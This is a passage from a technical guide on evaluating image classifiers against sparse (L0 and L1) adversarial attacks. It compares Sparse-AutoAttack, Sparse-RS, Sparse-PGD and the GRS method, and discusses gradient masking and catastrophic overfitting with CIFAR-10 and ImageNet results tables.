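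Minimum-norm attacks remain useful because one run of σ-zero or CornerSearch covers every k, whereas PGD0, Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS need a separate run for each k. A tester can use the resulting curve to find the budgets at which a model begins to fail, then run fixed-budget attacks at those budgets and at the claimed budget.

σ-zero as published minimises the number of changed colour values, not the number of changed pixels. Changing a second colour value in the same pixel adds as much to its objective as changing one in a new pixel, although it would add nothing to a pixel count. An attack with such an objective can look weak in a pixel test simply because it is not designed to group its changes in a few pixels. A tester can adapt the objective by replacing δᵢ² in the formula with the sum of the three squared changes in a pixel, and by applying the threshold to whole pixels. A report that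 uses this version needs to say so, because its results are no longer comparable with those of the original attack.

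## Sparse-AutoAttack, the L0 ensemble

The best L0 attack on one network can be weak on the next, as it can for L1. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024), in *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models*, responded with Sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of three attacks from the previous section. It runs them in this order:

1. Sparse-PGD with the unprojected gradient, for 10,000 iterations.
2. Sparse-PGD with the projected gradient, for 10,000 iterations.
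3. Sparse-RS, for 10,000 queries.

As in AutoAttack, each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Zhong and Liu ordered the attacks by speed and success rate. An appendix to their paper mentions five attacks but lists only these three, and the released code runs the same three. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), from the same research group, calls the ensemble the most powerful sparse attack.

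### Differences from AutoAttack

Zhong and Liu left out four features of the L1, L2 and L∞ versions. Adaptive step sizes, momentum (adding part of the previous step to the current one) and the logit-ratio loss did not improve the attack under an L0 budget. They dropped the fourth feature, targeted runs, because one long untargeted run was stronger than several targeted runs with the same total number of gradient computations. They give no numbers for these findings.

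Leaving out the logit-ratio loss may be a weakness, because all three members of Sparse-AutoAttack use the cross-entropy when they attack a robust network. A network with inflated scores could therefore weaken all three attacks without being robust. A tester can guard against this by also running Sparse-RS with the margin loss, as Croce and colleagues did originally. Inflating the scores enlarges the margin but doesn't change which swaps lower it.

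The code differs slightly from the paper. According to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the official script runs Sparse-PGD on the cross-entropy only while the margin is at least 0.5, then switches to the margin. The script also keeps the original Sparse-RS settings for ordinary networks and uses Zhong and Liu's settings only for robust ones. Someone testing a new kind of defense therefore still has to decide which settings apply, even though the ensemble is meant to need no tuning. Running Sparse-RS with both settings avoids this choice and adds little computation.

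### Cost

A forward pass computes a network's scores for an image, and a backward pass computes the gradient. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, an iteration of Sparse-PGD uses the equivalent of three forward passes and a query of Sparse-RS uses one. An image that survives the whole ensemble therefore requires the equivalent of 30,000 + 30,000 + 10,000 = 70,000 forward passes.

Most images use fewer units. On one L1-trained network in the next table, 80.7% of the images enter the first run, 18.8% survive it, and at most 17.9% survive the first two. The average is at most 0.807 × 3 + 0.188 × 3 + 0.179 × 1, or about 3.2 units per test image. The actual average is lower because each attack stops once it has broken an image.

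The order saves little time on a network that resists Sparse-PGD. On one that Zhong and Liu trained against this attack, the ensemble took 148 minutes for 1,000 images on a V100 graphics processor, about as long as its three members took separately. The full CIFAR-10 test set would take about 25 hours at that rate. Sparse-RS was the slowest member, at 59 minutes, against 42 and 45 for the two versions of Sparse-PGD, although each of its queries takes only a third as much computation by the count above. That count covers only computation in the network and is a rough guide to running time.

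Zhong, Huang and Liu provide one script that runs the ensemble and another that runs any member alone on all images. The second takes longer, but it shows how strong each attack is on its own, which helps a tester notice misleading gradients.

### Results on networks trained against other norms

Zhong and Liu attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at k = 20 pixels. The table gives the robust accuracy of ten networks, in percent. The second column names what distinguishes each network's adversarial training, such as extra images or a particular loss.

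| Trained against | Ingredient | No attack | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-RS | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | generated data | 87.4 | 15.6 | 9.0 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| L∞ | proxy distributions | 84.6 | 14.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| L∞ | decoupled KL loss | 92.2 | 15.8 | 9.9 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| L∞ | diffusion models | 92.4 | 15.1 | 9.9 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| L2 | helper examples | 90.6 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
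| L2 | proxy distributions | 89.8 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 4.9 |
| L2 | diffusion models | 95.2 | 12.0 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| L2 | data augmentation | 91.8 | 19.2 | 15.8 | 18.8 | 14.1 |
| L1 | l1-APGD | 80.7 | 18.8 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| L1 | Fast-EG | 76.2 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 24.6 | 16.8 |

Sparse-RS was the strongest single attack on all four L∞-trained networks. Unprojected Sparse-PGD was strongest on three of the four L2-trained networks, and projected Sparse-PGD was strongest on the fourth and on both L1-trained networks. The ensemble lowered robust accuracy by 0.8 to 1.8 points more than the strongest single attack, or 80 to 180 images. Relying on the wrong attack makes a much larger difference, since unprojected Sparse-PGD alone would have given the first network a robust accuracy of 15.6% instead of 5.3%.

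A tester can't reliably predict the best attack from the norm used in training. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, projected Sparse-PGD left an L∞-trained transformer with 9.7% accuracy and Sparse-RS left it with 16.3%, the reverse of the pattern in the table. The best attack also depends on the budget. On a robust ImageNet ResNet-18, Sparse-RS was stronger at 20 pixels, leaving 12.7% accuracy compared with 14.4% for projected Sparse-PGD, but weaker at 100 pixels, leaving 4.1% compared with 1.3%.

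According to Zhong and Liu, random search works better when the budget k is small because there are fewer sets of pixels to try. It can do badly when both the image and the budget are large. On traffic-sign photographs resized to 224 by 224 pixels, with k = 600, Sparse-RS reduced an ordinary network's robust accuracy to 18.0%, while each version of Sparse-PGD reduced it to 0.3%.

The two L1-trained networks kept only about 17% accuracy. The network that Croce and Hein trained with l1-APGD kept 60.3% under the L1 ensemble at ε = 12. It has higher clean accuracy than the l1-APGD network in the table, so the two are different networks, but the training method is the same. Robustness to L1 attacks therefore does not establish robustness to L0 attacks.

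L1 training does help, however. Both networks did better at k = 20 than any of the L2-trained or L∞-trained ones. Zhong and Liu suggest that this is because the L1 norm is the tightest convex approximation of the L0 norm, and because L1 attacks produce fairly sparse changes. The advantage depends on the budget, as these results for the ensemble show:

| Network | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
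| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞, diffusion models | 22.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| L2, data augmentation | 43.8 | 25.5 | 14.1 |
| L1, l1-APGD | 45.9 | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| L1, Fast-EG | 43.2 | 28.0 | 16.8 |

At ten pixels, the L2-trained network was slightly ahead of the Fast-EG one. At 20 pixels, it was almost three points behind.

### Patches as a check on the ensemble

Zhong and Liu also built a version of the ensemble that confines its changes to shapes, such as whole rows or square patches. They treat these as separate threat models, but a change to a small patch also fits within an ordinary pixel budget. Two 3 by 3 patches cover at most 18 pixels, so any image broken by changing them also counts as broken at k = 20.

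This makes it possible to check the ordinary ensemble, which appeared to be the weaker attack in two comparisons. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against Sparse-PGD, robust accuracy was 61.7% under the ordinary ensemble at k = 20 and 46.7% under the version limited to two 3 by 3 patches. On a similarly trained network for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it was 61.2% under the ordinary ensemble at k = 200 and 10.0% under two 10 by 10 patches, which also cover at most 200 pixels. The clean accuracies match in both comparisons, so each appears to use a single network. If so, the ordinary ensemble overstated robustness by at least 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 51 on ImageNet-100.

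Patches restrict the attacker but make the search much easier. A 3 by 3 patch has 900 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image, so there are about 400,000 ways to place two patches, compared with about 5.5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels. The patch version of Sparse-PGD also takes steps a twentieth of the usual size, which may have helped. Zhong and Liu give no patch results for networks trained against L∞, L2 or L1 changes, so the gap for those networks is unknown. Patch runs that stay within k pixels are a useful addition to any L0 test.

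### GRS

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a 2026 preprint, argues that a single attack can replace the ensemble. Pixel attacks all propose a new set of pixels and colours, then decide whether to accept it. Sparse-PGD follows the gradient and accepts every step, even one that makes the attack less successful. Sparse-RS proposes changes at random and accepts only improvements. The preprint's attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses the gradient to propose a change and the actual loss to decide whether to accept it.

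The gradient is a poor basis for that decision because an L0 attack makes large changes to individual pixels. Suppose the gradient with respect to one pixel's three colour values changes by at most λ per unit of Euclidean distance. The linear prediction for a change v to that pixel is then wrong by at most λ‖v‖²/2. Each colour value can move by up to 1, so ‖v‖² can reach 3 and the error can reach 1.5λ, which means that a predicted improvement smaller than this may not occur.

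A simple model shows how much the acceptance rule can matter when the gradient is useless. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful and an attacker with k = 20 needs ten of them. A set of 20 pixels chosen without any information contains ten helpful ones with probability at most

C(20, 10) × (50/1024)¹⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸.

An attack that accepts every step would need around 70 million steps. One that swaps a single random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements would need about 300, by the calculation used for Sparse-RS in the previous section.

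GRS needs two scores to make its proposals. Let gᵢⱼ be the derivative of the margin with respect to colour value j of pixel i. (While the margin is 0.5 or more, GRS uses the negative cross-entropy instead.) For an unchanged pixel, the score is the largest predicted fall in the margin from changing it:

addᵢ = Σⱼ max{−gᵢⱼ(1 − xᵢⱼ), gᵢⱼxᵢⱼ}.

The maximum picks the better end of the scale for each colour value, which is 1 if the derivative is negative and 0 if it is positive. A pixel with colours (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and derivatives (−1, 0.4, −0.5) should therefore become (1, 0, 1), with a predicted fall of 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 1.05. For a pixel that the attack has already changed, the score estimates how much the change contributes:

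dropᵢ = −Σⱼ gᵢⱼ(x′ᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ).

The attack starts from k random pixels with random colours. Each iteration then works as follows:

1. Set the number of pixels to swap, q, by a shrinking schedule like that of Sparse-RS, starting at 0.8k.
2. Rescale each set of scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Write z for the rescaled score, with its sign reversed for the drop scores so that pixels that contribute little get a high z.
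3. Draw q unchanged pixels with probabilities proportional to exp(z/4), and q changed pixels with probabilities proportional to exp(z).
4. Return the changed pixels to their original colours, and give the new ones the colours that the gradient favours.
5. Compute the margin and gradient of the candidate. Keep it if its margin is lower than the current one, and discard it otherwise.
6. After a rejection, bar all the pixels just proposed until the attack next accepts a candidate. If too few pixels remain on either side, clear the list.

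The divisor inside the exponential, called the temperature, controls how closely the draw follows the ranking. A pixel two standard deviations above the mean is 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one at temperature 4, and 7.4 times as likely at temperature 1. GRS follows the ranking loosely when it adds pixels because the top of that ranking is often wrong. The ranking for dropping pixels is often more reliable, so GRS follows it more closely.

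The preprint condenses these choices into five rules and tests what happens without them:

| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Accept a candidate only if the loss improves | Accepting every candidate raised robust accuracy by 11.5 to 29.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.1 to 24.0 on ImageNet |
| Follow the add ranking loosely | Temperature 1 instead of 4 raised it from 7.4% to 13.0% and from 7.8% to 11.0% on two ImageNet networks |
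| Follow the drop ranking more closely | With random additions, temperature 1 instead of random drops lowered it from 9.8% to 8.8% and from 9.4% to 8.2% on the same networks |
| Set a new pixel's colours from the gradient, then leave them | Random extreme colours raised it by 0.9 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 |
| Do not propose a pixel twice before accepting a candidate | Dropping the rule raised it by 1.1 to 2.0 points on three robust ImageNet networks, by 4.0 on one trained against Sparse-PGD, and by at most 0.4 elsewhere |

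In the ablation of GRS, the acceptance rule had by far the largest effect. On the L∞-trained network with generated data, GRS reduced robust accuracy to 4.6%, but only to 26.1% when it accepted every candidate. Projected Sparse-PGD also accepts every step, yet it reduced robust accuracy to 9.4% on the same images. It keeps a running score for each pixel, which probably makes up for part of the missing check. The ablation therefore shows that GRS depends on its acceptance rule, but not that this rule alone explains its lead over Sparse-PGD.

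### GRS against the ensemble

The main test covers 18 combinations of network and k. Thirteen use CIFAR-10, with an ordinary network tested at k = 5 and k = 10 and eleven robust networks at k = 20. The other five use ImageNet networks at k = 50. Every attack ran for 10,000 iterations or queries, on images that were not used to choose GRS's settings.

GRS was stronger than the ensemble, or within one point of it, in 17 of the 18 settings. It was statistically significantly stronger in eight, by a paired test on the images that only one of the two attacks broke. GRS uses 3 units per surviving image, and the ensemble uses 7. The table shows six of the settings, with robust accuracies in percent and the number of images that only one attack broke.

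| Network | Images | Ensemble | GRS | Only ensemble broke | Only GRS broke | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, generated data | 2,000 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 15 | 49 | 3.8 |
| L2, proxy distributions | 2,000 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 50 | 15 | 3.9 |
| L2, data augmentation | 1,000 | 13.7 | 11.8 | 7 | 26 | 11.1 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 13 | 6 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 16 | 15 | 6.1 |
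| ImageNet, robust transformer | 1,000 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 30 | 50 | 23.4 |

The ensemble was significantly stronger on the L2-trained network with proxy distributions. More computation did not reverse that result, since an earlier version of GRS, which did equally well on CIFAR-10 overall, still left 5.6% robust accuracy after 23,000 steps, with almost the same amount of computation as the ensemble. The two Sparse-PGD runs alone left 4.9%, so the ensemble succeeded there almost entirely because of its gradient attacks. The ensemble also did better on the ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 at k = 100, with 0.3% to 0.9%, and at k = 50 in one of three runs with different random seeds.

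None of the tested networks was trained against L1 changes, so a tester with an L1-trained network can't assume that GRS will match the ensemble. Sparse-PGD is much stronger than Sparse-RS on L1-trained networks, as it was on the L2-trained network where GRS lost to the ensemble. The same gap appeared on other networks where GRS did well, including the transformers, so it does not predict that GRS will fail.

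On CIFAR-10, the three members of the ensemble took 3.7 to 5.0 times as long as GRS, but each member ran on every image in that comparison. In normal use, the later members skip images that are already broken, so GRS's speed advantage is smaller than these figures suggest. According to the preprint, code and results for every image will follow. As of early October 2026, no public code or independent replication seems to exist.

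### Which attacks to run

For a quick check, a tester can run projected Sparse-PGD for 1,000 iterations, which takes at most 0.3 units per image. If the attack breaks more images than the claim allows, the claim is false and no further test is needed. If it doesn't, the result is only weak evidence for the claim, because networks trained against sparse attacks can resist Sparse-PGD and still fail against Sparse-RS.

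With 4 units, the best choice among attacks with public code is probably projected Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS, both at full length. On the ten networks that Zhong and Liu tested, the better of the two gave a robust accuracy at most 3.3 points above the full ensemble's, and counting the images that either one breaks can only reduce the gap. GRS takes 3 units and would probably do better on most networks, but the tester has to write the code. The tester can check that code against the 4.6% in the table above, which was measured on CIFAR-10 test images 2000–3999.

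A test meant for publication should include the full ensemble, partly because earlier papers report its results. Running GRS on the surviving images then takes little extra compute. On the L1-trained networks, about 17% of the images survive the ensemble, so GRS would add at most about 0.5 units per test image. In the preprint's tests on the nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against L∞ or L2 changes, adding GRS to the ensemble lowered robust accuracy by 0.8 to 3.4 points.

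Some of this gain comes from making more attempts. On CIFAR-10, two runs of the earlier version of GRS with different random seeds did about as well as the ensemble and GRS combined, using 6 units instead of 10. The two runs gave lower robust accuracy on six of the 13 settings, higher on six, and the same on one. The largest difference was 1.2 points in favour of the combination, on the L2-trained network where GRS is weak. Combining different attacks therefore mainly helps on networks where one attack happens to work better than the others, and a tester can't identify those networks beforehand.

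For a network trained against sparse attacks, patch runs should take priority over extra random seeds. On the CIFAR-10 network trained against Sparse-PGD, adding GRS to the ensemble lowered robust accuracy by 5 points, while two small patches lowered it by 15.

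## Gradient masking under sparse attacks

A gradient attack can fail on a network that is easy to fool. If the gradient leads the attack to the wrong pixels or colours, the network looks more robust than it is.

Gradients can fail to guide a sparse attack for two reasons. First, the design or training of a defense can make them useless, which researchers usually call gradient masking. Second, even on an undefended network, the linear prediction they give can be wrong about a full pixel change. A better general-purpose attack may solve the second problem, but the first may require an attack designed for the specific defense.

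### Why full pixel changes are hard to predict

The previous section gave a bound on the error of a linear prediction for one pixel, which is Lemma 1 in the GRS preprint, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the margin with respect to the C colour values of pixel i (C = 3 in a colour image). If an attacker changes that pixel by v, the predicted change in the margin is gᵢ·v and the true change is Δm, with

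|Δm − gᵢ·v| ≤ λᵢ‖v‖²/2 ≤ λᵢC/2.

Moving the pixel's colours by a distance t changes gᵢ by at most λᵢt. The prediction uses the gradient at the starting point for the whole move, but the gradient changes along the way. This change grows from zero to at most λᵢ‖v‖, so its average is at most λᵢ‖v‖/2. Multiplying this average by the distance ‖v‖ gives the bound.

The largest possible error therefore grows with the square of the change, while the predicted effect grows in proportion to it. Turning a black pixel white moves each colour value by 1. The usual L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 lets each value move by 8/255, about 32 times less. For the smaller change, the predicted effect is about 32 times smaller, but the largest possible error in that prediction is about 1,000 times smaller.

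For example, suppose the margin depends on the change v to one grey-scale pixel as m = 0.3 − 0.4v + 0.6v². The slope at v = 0 is −0.4, so the linear prediction at v = 1 is a margin of −0.1, which would be a successful attack. The true margin is 0.5, higher than before the change. A change of 0.1 would lower the margin to 0.266, close to the predicted 0.26. The slope changes by 1.2 per unit, so the error bound at v = 1 is 0.6, equal to the actual error.

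The same bound guarantees the order of two pixels only if their predicted effects differ by more than the sum of their error bounds. The preprint doesn't estimate λᵢ, and many networks have gradients that jump at certain points, so the bound explains the errors but can't be used to predict them for a given network.

Measured prediction errors are large even where nothing suggests a masking defense. On a robust ImageNet ResNet-18, the preprint tested the 0.1% of unchanged pixels with the largest predicted effect. The margin was predicted to fall by 0.074 on average, but it rose by 0.020. On the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network with generated data, the margin fell by 0.072, against a predicted 0.461. Sparse-PGD still reduced both networks' robust accuracy to below 10%, with budgets of 50 pixels on ImageNet and 20 on CIFAR-10. An attack can tolerate many wrong predictions if it recomputes the gradient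 often and the image has enough pixels whose change would help it succeed.

L1 attacks are less exposed to this problem because their allowed set is convex, which lets them build up a large change in small steps and compute a new gradient after each one. For example, when l1-APGD reaches its smallest step size at ε = 12 and changes about 25 colour values at a time, each value moves by only about 0.05.

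### A defense with jumps in its scores

The k-winners-take-all defense, which Xiao, Zhong and Zheng proposed in 2020, replaces the network's activation functions with one that keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. (This k is unrelated to an L0 budget.) A slight change to the image can alter which outputs are largest, which makes the scores jump. The gradient does not reflect these jumps because it is computed only through the current winners.

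The table compares short and longer attack runs by Croce and Hein on such a network at ε = 12. It shows robust accuracy in percent on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The network classified 79.4% of these images correctly before the attacks. The short runs used 100 iterations (nine times as many for EAD) or 5,000 queries. In the longer runs, ALMA and EAD used ten times as many iterations, and the other white-box attacks used five to ten restarts.

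| Attack | Type | Short run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | white-box | 78.9 | 78.6 |
| ALMA | white-box | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| B&B | white-box | 72.6 | 59.3 |
| EAD | white-box | 44.9 | 34.4 |
| l1-APGD, cross-entropy | white-box | 41.4 | 32.2 |
| SLIDE | white-box | 33.3 | 22.5 |
| Pointwise Attack | black-box | 36.2 | – |
| L1 Square Attack | black-box | 20.2 | – |

FAB broke only five of 794 images, so a tester who ran no other attack would have concluded that the defense was nearly perfect. L1 Square Attack, which uses no gradients, broke 592 of the same 794.

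Among the white-box attacks, FAB and B&B did worse than SLIDE and l1-APGD, probably because they assume that the boundary between classes is roughly flat near the current image, which is a poor assumption when the scores jump. SLIDE and l1-APGD take steps of a set size in the direction of the gradient, so they reach many different images even when the gradient is wrong. SLIDE was stronger when it changed fewer colour values per step. A single short run left robust accuracy at 28.2% when each step changed 0.1% of the values and at 45.4% when it changed 10%, so the default of 1% was not the best setting here.

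### Networks trained against Sparse-PGD

Adversarial training can also give a network misleading gradients, even when the network has no unusual components. Two CIFAR-10 networks that Zhong and Liu trained against Sparse-PGD appear in several later tests. The first, sAT, was trained with ordinary adversarial training, using 20 steps of Sparse-PGD per example. The second, sTRADES, was trained against the same attack with the TRADES loss, which balances accuracy on clean images against stable predictions under attack.

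*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* gives these robust accuracies in percent for both networks at k = 20 pixels:

| Attack | Type | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 84.5 | 89.8 |
| SAIF | white-box | 76.6 | 84.9 |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | white-box | 75.9 | 84.6 |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | white-box | 75.3 | 81.7 |
| CornerSearch | black-box | 52.1 | 69.9 |
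| Sparse-RS | black-box | 36.2 | 61.8 |

On sAT, the better Sparse-PGD run broke about 9% of all test images, while Sparse-RS broke 48%. The gap on sTRADES was smaller but still 20 points.

More gradient-based attacks would not have exposed the problem. On 2,000 images, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that sAT kept 75.7% accuracy under PGD0 and 78.4% under σ-zero. Its accuracy under GreedyPixel, which ranks pixels by their gradients, was 73.5%. In all, six attacks with quite different algorithms put the robust accuracy of sAT between 73% and 79%, which was at least 37 points too high. Their agreement was weak evidence that the estimate was right, because they all used the same gradients to choose pixels.

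Larger images show the same pattern. An sAT network for ImageNet-100 kept 77.8% under unprojected Sparse-PGD at k = 200 and 61.4% under Sparse-RS.

Training against sparse attacks can produce a narrower gap than this. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* also trained CIFAR-10 networks with a single step of Sparse-PGD, but with soft labels (which give the wrong classes some probability) and a loss that combines clean and attacked images. The best of these networks kept 67.2% accuracy under projected Sparse-PGD and 65.4% under Sparse-RS. Its accuracy under the full ensemble was 63.0%, slightly above that of sTRADES, so its much lower accuracy under Sparse-PGD does not mean it was less robust than sTRADES.

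### Measuring how far the gradient can be trusted

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared predicted and true changes in the margin on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet networks to find out where gradients are misleading. It ran a search similar to GRS and stopped it shortly before step 1,000. For 64 images that were still unbroken, it then altered one pixel at a time, setting each unchanged pixel to the best colour according to the gradient and restoring each changed pixel to its original colour. It ran the network on every resulting image to measure the true change in the margin.

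The table shows the results for seven of the networks. The first column of numbers is the correlation between the predicted and true effects of changing a pixel. The second and third are rank correlations, which compare only the order of the pixels. The second is for changing new pixels, and the third is for restoring changed ones. The last column shows how often the favoured colour was the best of the eight extreme colours, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance.

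| Network | Size of effect | Order, new pixels | Order, changed pixels | Best colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, generated data | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 31% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, proxy distributions | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | −0.29 | −0.24 | −0.15 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | −0.13 | −0.17 | −0.14 | 11% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.43 | 21% |
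| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 15% |

On sAT and sTRADES, the gradient was misleading. Changing pixels with a larger predicted benefit tended to bring a smaller real benefit, and the colour indicated by the gradient was no better than a random extreme colour.

However, a negative correlation does not prove that a defense masks its gradients. The correlation for the size of the effect was also negative on both ordinary networks, where projected Sparse-PGD works well. The attack left the ordinary ImageNet network with only 3.7% robust accuracy at k = 50. One explanation is that the measurements cover only images that had survived almost 1,000 steps, and the gradient may be more helpful on the many images where the attack succeeds sooner.

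The order of the changed pixels separates the cases better. Its correlation was negative on only two of the 17 networks, sAT and sTRADES, where an attack tends to discard the pixels that help it most. Across the 12 CIFAR-10 networks, this correlation closely tracked the difference between Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD, and Sparse-PGD was ahead on the five networks with the highest correlation. The pattern does not extend to ImageNet, where Sparse-RS was the stronger attack on two robust ResNet-50 networks at k = 50 even though the correlation on both was about 0.65.

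### Masking on L∞-trained MNIST networks

Training against one norm can mask gradients for attacks in others. Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained against L∞ changes on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, learned features that had this effect.

MNIST images are almost entirely black and white, which allows a simple defense against L∞ attacks. If a network in effect rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, an attacker who may move each pixel by 0.3 cannot turn a black pixel white. The rounding also makes the gradient zero, since a small change has no effect on the rounded value. But an L1 attacker can flip a pixel by moving it slightly more than 0.5. With a budget of ε = 10, that attacker could flip 19 black pixels, but the gradient would give no information about which ones to choose.

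Tramèr and Boneh then trained a network against L1, L2 and L∞ gradient attacks together. It resisted the L∞ attacks and appeared to resist the other two, but its accuracy fell to 52% under gradient-free attacks. They concluded that adversarial training can lead to gradient masking even with strong training attacks, contrary to what earlier work had assumed.

L∞ training did not cause gradient masking on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein tested four L∞-trained networks with ordinary activation functions at ε = 12, and l1-APGD gave robust accuracies 17 to 21 points lower than L1 Square Attack. A tester therefore cannot infer masking from the training norm alone, or rule it out on one dataset because of results on another.

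### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training can lower the loss either by making the network robust or by teaching it to defeat the particular attack used in training. In catastrophic overfitting, the second happens, so the robust accuracy in the training log overstates the network's robustness.

The best-known cases of gradient masking come from L∞ training with one gradient step per example. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes how a network can lose its robustness within a single pass through the training data. The paper attributes this failure to the network becoming highly non-linear around the images, so that one gradient step no longer finds a harmful change. It also shows that the failure can occur even with a single convolutional layer that has only a few filters.

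Training with several attack steps can also fail under L1 budgets. Croce and Hein trained a network on ten-step SLIDE that was at first robust to l1-APGD. Around training iteration 4,000, its accuracy under l1-APGD collapsed on both training and test images, while its accuracy under SLIDE remained high on both. Testing with SLIDE on new images would therefore have missed the failure that l1-APGD revealed.

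Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE causes this by always changing about the same number of colour values, so the network never trains on the rest of the allowed set. When they made SLIDE change 5% of the values per step instead of 1%, the collapse did not occur, but robust accuracy reached only about 50%, compared with 59.7% after training with l1-APGD.

They also report two earlier failures. Maini and colleagues found that training on L1 PGD alone caused severe gradient masking and left a CIFAR-10 network with less than 8% robust accuracy at ε = 12. In 2020, Liu and colleagues trained a network against L1 changes and measured its robustness with L1 PGD, the kind of attack used in training. The B&B attack reduced the measured robust accuracy by more than half.

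Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) traced the failure of one-step training for L0 budgets to the attack's poor choice of pixels in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations*. An earlier version of their study, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, shows that accuracy under the training attack can be misleading. A network trained on one step of Sparse-PGD at k = 20 correctly classified 77.5% of clean test images and 90.4% of images that the same attack had changed, but its accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack was 0.0%.

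If a network's accuracy rises under attack, something is clearly wrong, since the attacker could have left the image alone. The network has probably learned to infer the correct class from the changes to the image. The attack uses that class to compute its gradient, so the pixels and colours it chooses can reveal it.

After one-step training in L∞ or L2, the training attack can fail because its changes are the wrong size. To check for the same problem in L0, the study scaled the changes down in steps. Applying a fifth of each change reduced accuracy to 69.1%, the lowest value at any scale but still far above the true accuracy under attack, which was zero. The successful changes also used very different pixels from those the one-step attack had picked. A tester whose L0 attack fails therefore has to search for other pixels, because rescaling the changes won't fix the test.

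The collapse may also be hard to spot in the training log. In other norms, accuracy under the training attack rises sharply at the moment real robustness disappears. The L0 runs showed no such moment, but their clean accuracy fluctuated strongly throughout. Training with 20 attack steps does not always prevent collapse, since a 20-step version of sAT also collapsed when its training attack continued after fooling the network. The published sAT network was trained with an attack that stops at the first success. Its accuracy is 75% under Sparse-PGD but 36% under Sparse-RS, which looks like a milder form of the same overfitting.

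### Comparing white-box and black-box attacks

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed several signs of gradient masking in 2018. These signs also apply to sparse attacks, but a tester needs to know what results look like on networks without masking.

One sign of gradient masking is a black-box attack that beats the white-box attacks, since an attacker with more information should do at least as well. This sign is reliable for L1 budgets. On the k-winners-take-all network that Croce and Hein tested, the black-box L1 Square Attack left robust accuracy 21 points lower than a short run of the white-box l1-APGD did. On the other eleven CIFAR-10 networks they tested, it left robust accuracy 8 to 23 points higher.

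For L0 budgets, a small lead for the black-box attack is normal. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that Sparse-RS beat the better Sparse-PGD run by 0.8 to 2.9 points on four of five L∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks, and by 7.4 points on a robust ImageNet ResNet-50 at k = 20. Sparse-RS led by 39.8 points on sAT and 19.1 points on sTRADES. The sparse setting alone can produce a lead of a few points, but a lead of 20 points or more needs explaining.

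The results for individual images also show that adding both Sparse-PGD runs to Sparse-RS did not lower robust accuracy on sAT and lowered it by 0.1 points on sTRADES. On the five L∞-trained networks, where the gradients are more useful, adding them lowered it by 0.6 to 7.4 points.

This comparison can miss masking when the black-box attack is also weak. On a robust ImageNet transformer at k = 100, Sparse-RS left 34.0% accuracy and Sparse-PGD left 15.8%. If a defense on such a network masked its gradients, the two attacks might leave similar accuracy, and the comparison would not reveal the masking. The comparison also depends on informative scores. If a defense rounds its scores, Sparse-RS can miss the small improvements that distinguish helpful swaps from useless ones. Detecting this requires a hard-label attack or one adapted to the defense.

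### Increasing the budget

Robust accuracy must be low once the attack budget is large enough. An L0 attacker who may change all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image can replace it entirely. An L1 attacker with ε = 1,536 can turn any CIFAR-10 image into the same uniform grey, because no colour value is more than 0.5 from mid-grey. The network assigns that grey image to one class, which contains a tenth of the test images. True robust accuracy at this budget is therefore at most 10%, and an attack that leaves accuracy above that has failed.

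The slope at smaller budgets is informative too. This table shows robust accuracy in percent from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, measured on 2,000 images at k = 20 and 1,000 images at the other budgets:

| Network | Attack | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 20 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, generated data | Sparse-PGD, projected | 52.8 | 31.3 | 17.6 | 9.4 | 1.3 |
| L∞, generated data | Sparse-RS | 45.5 | 24.9 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
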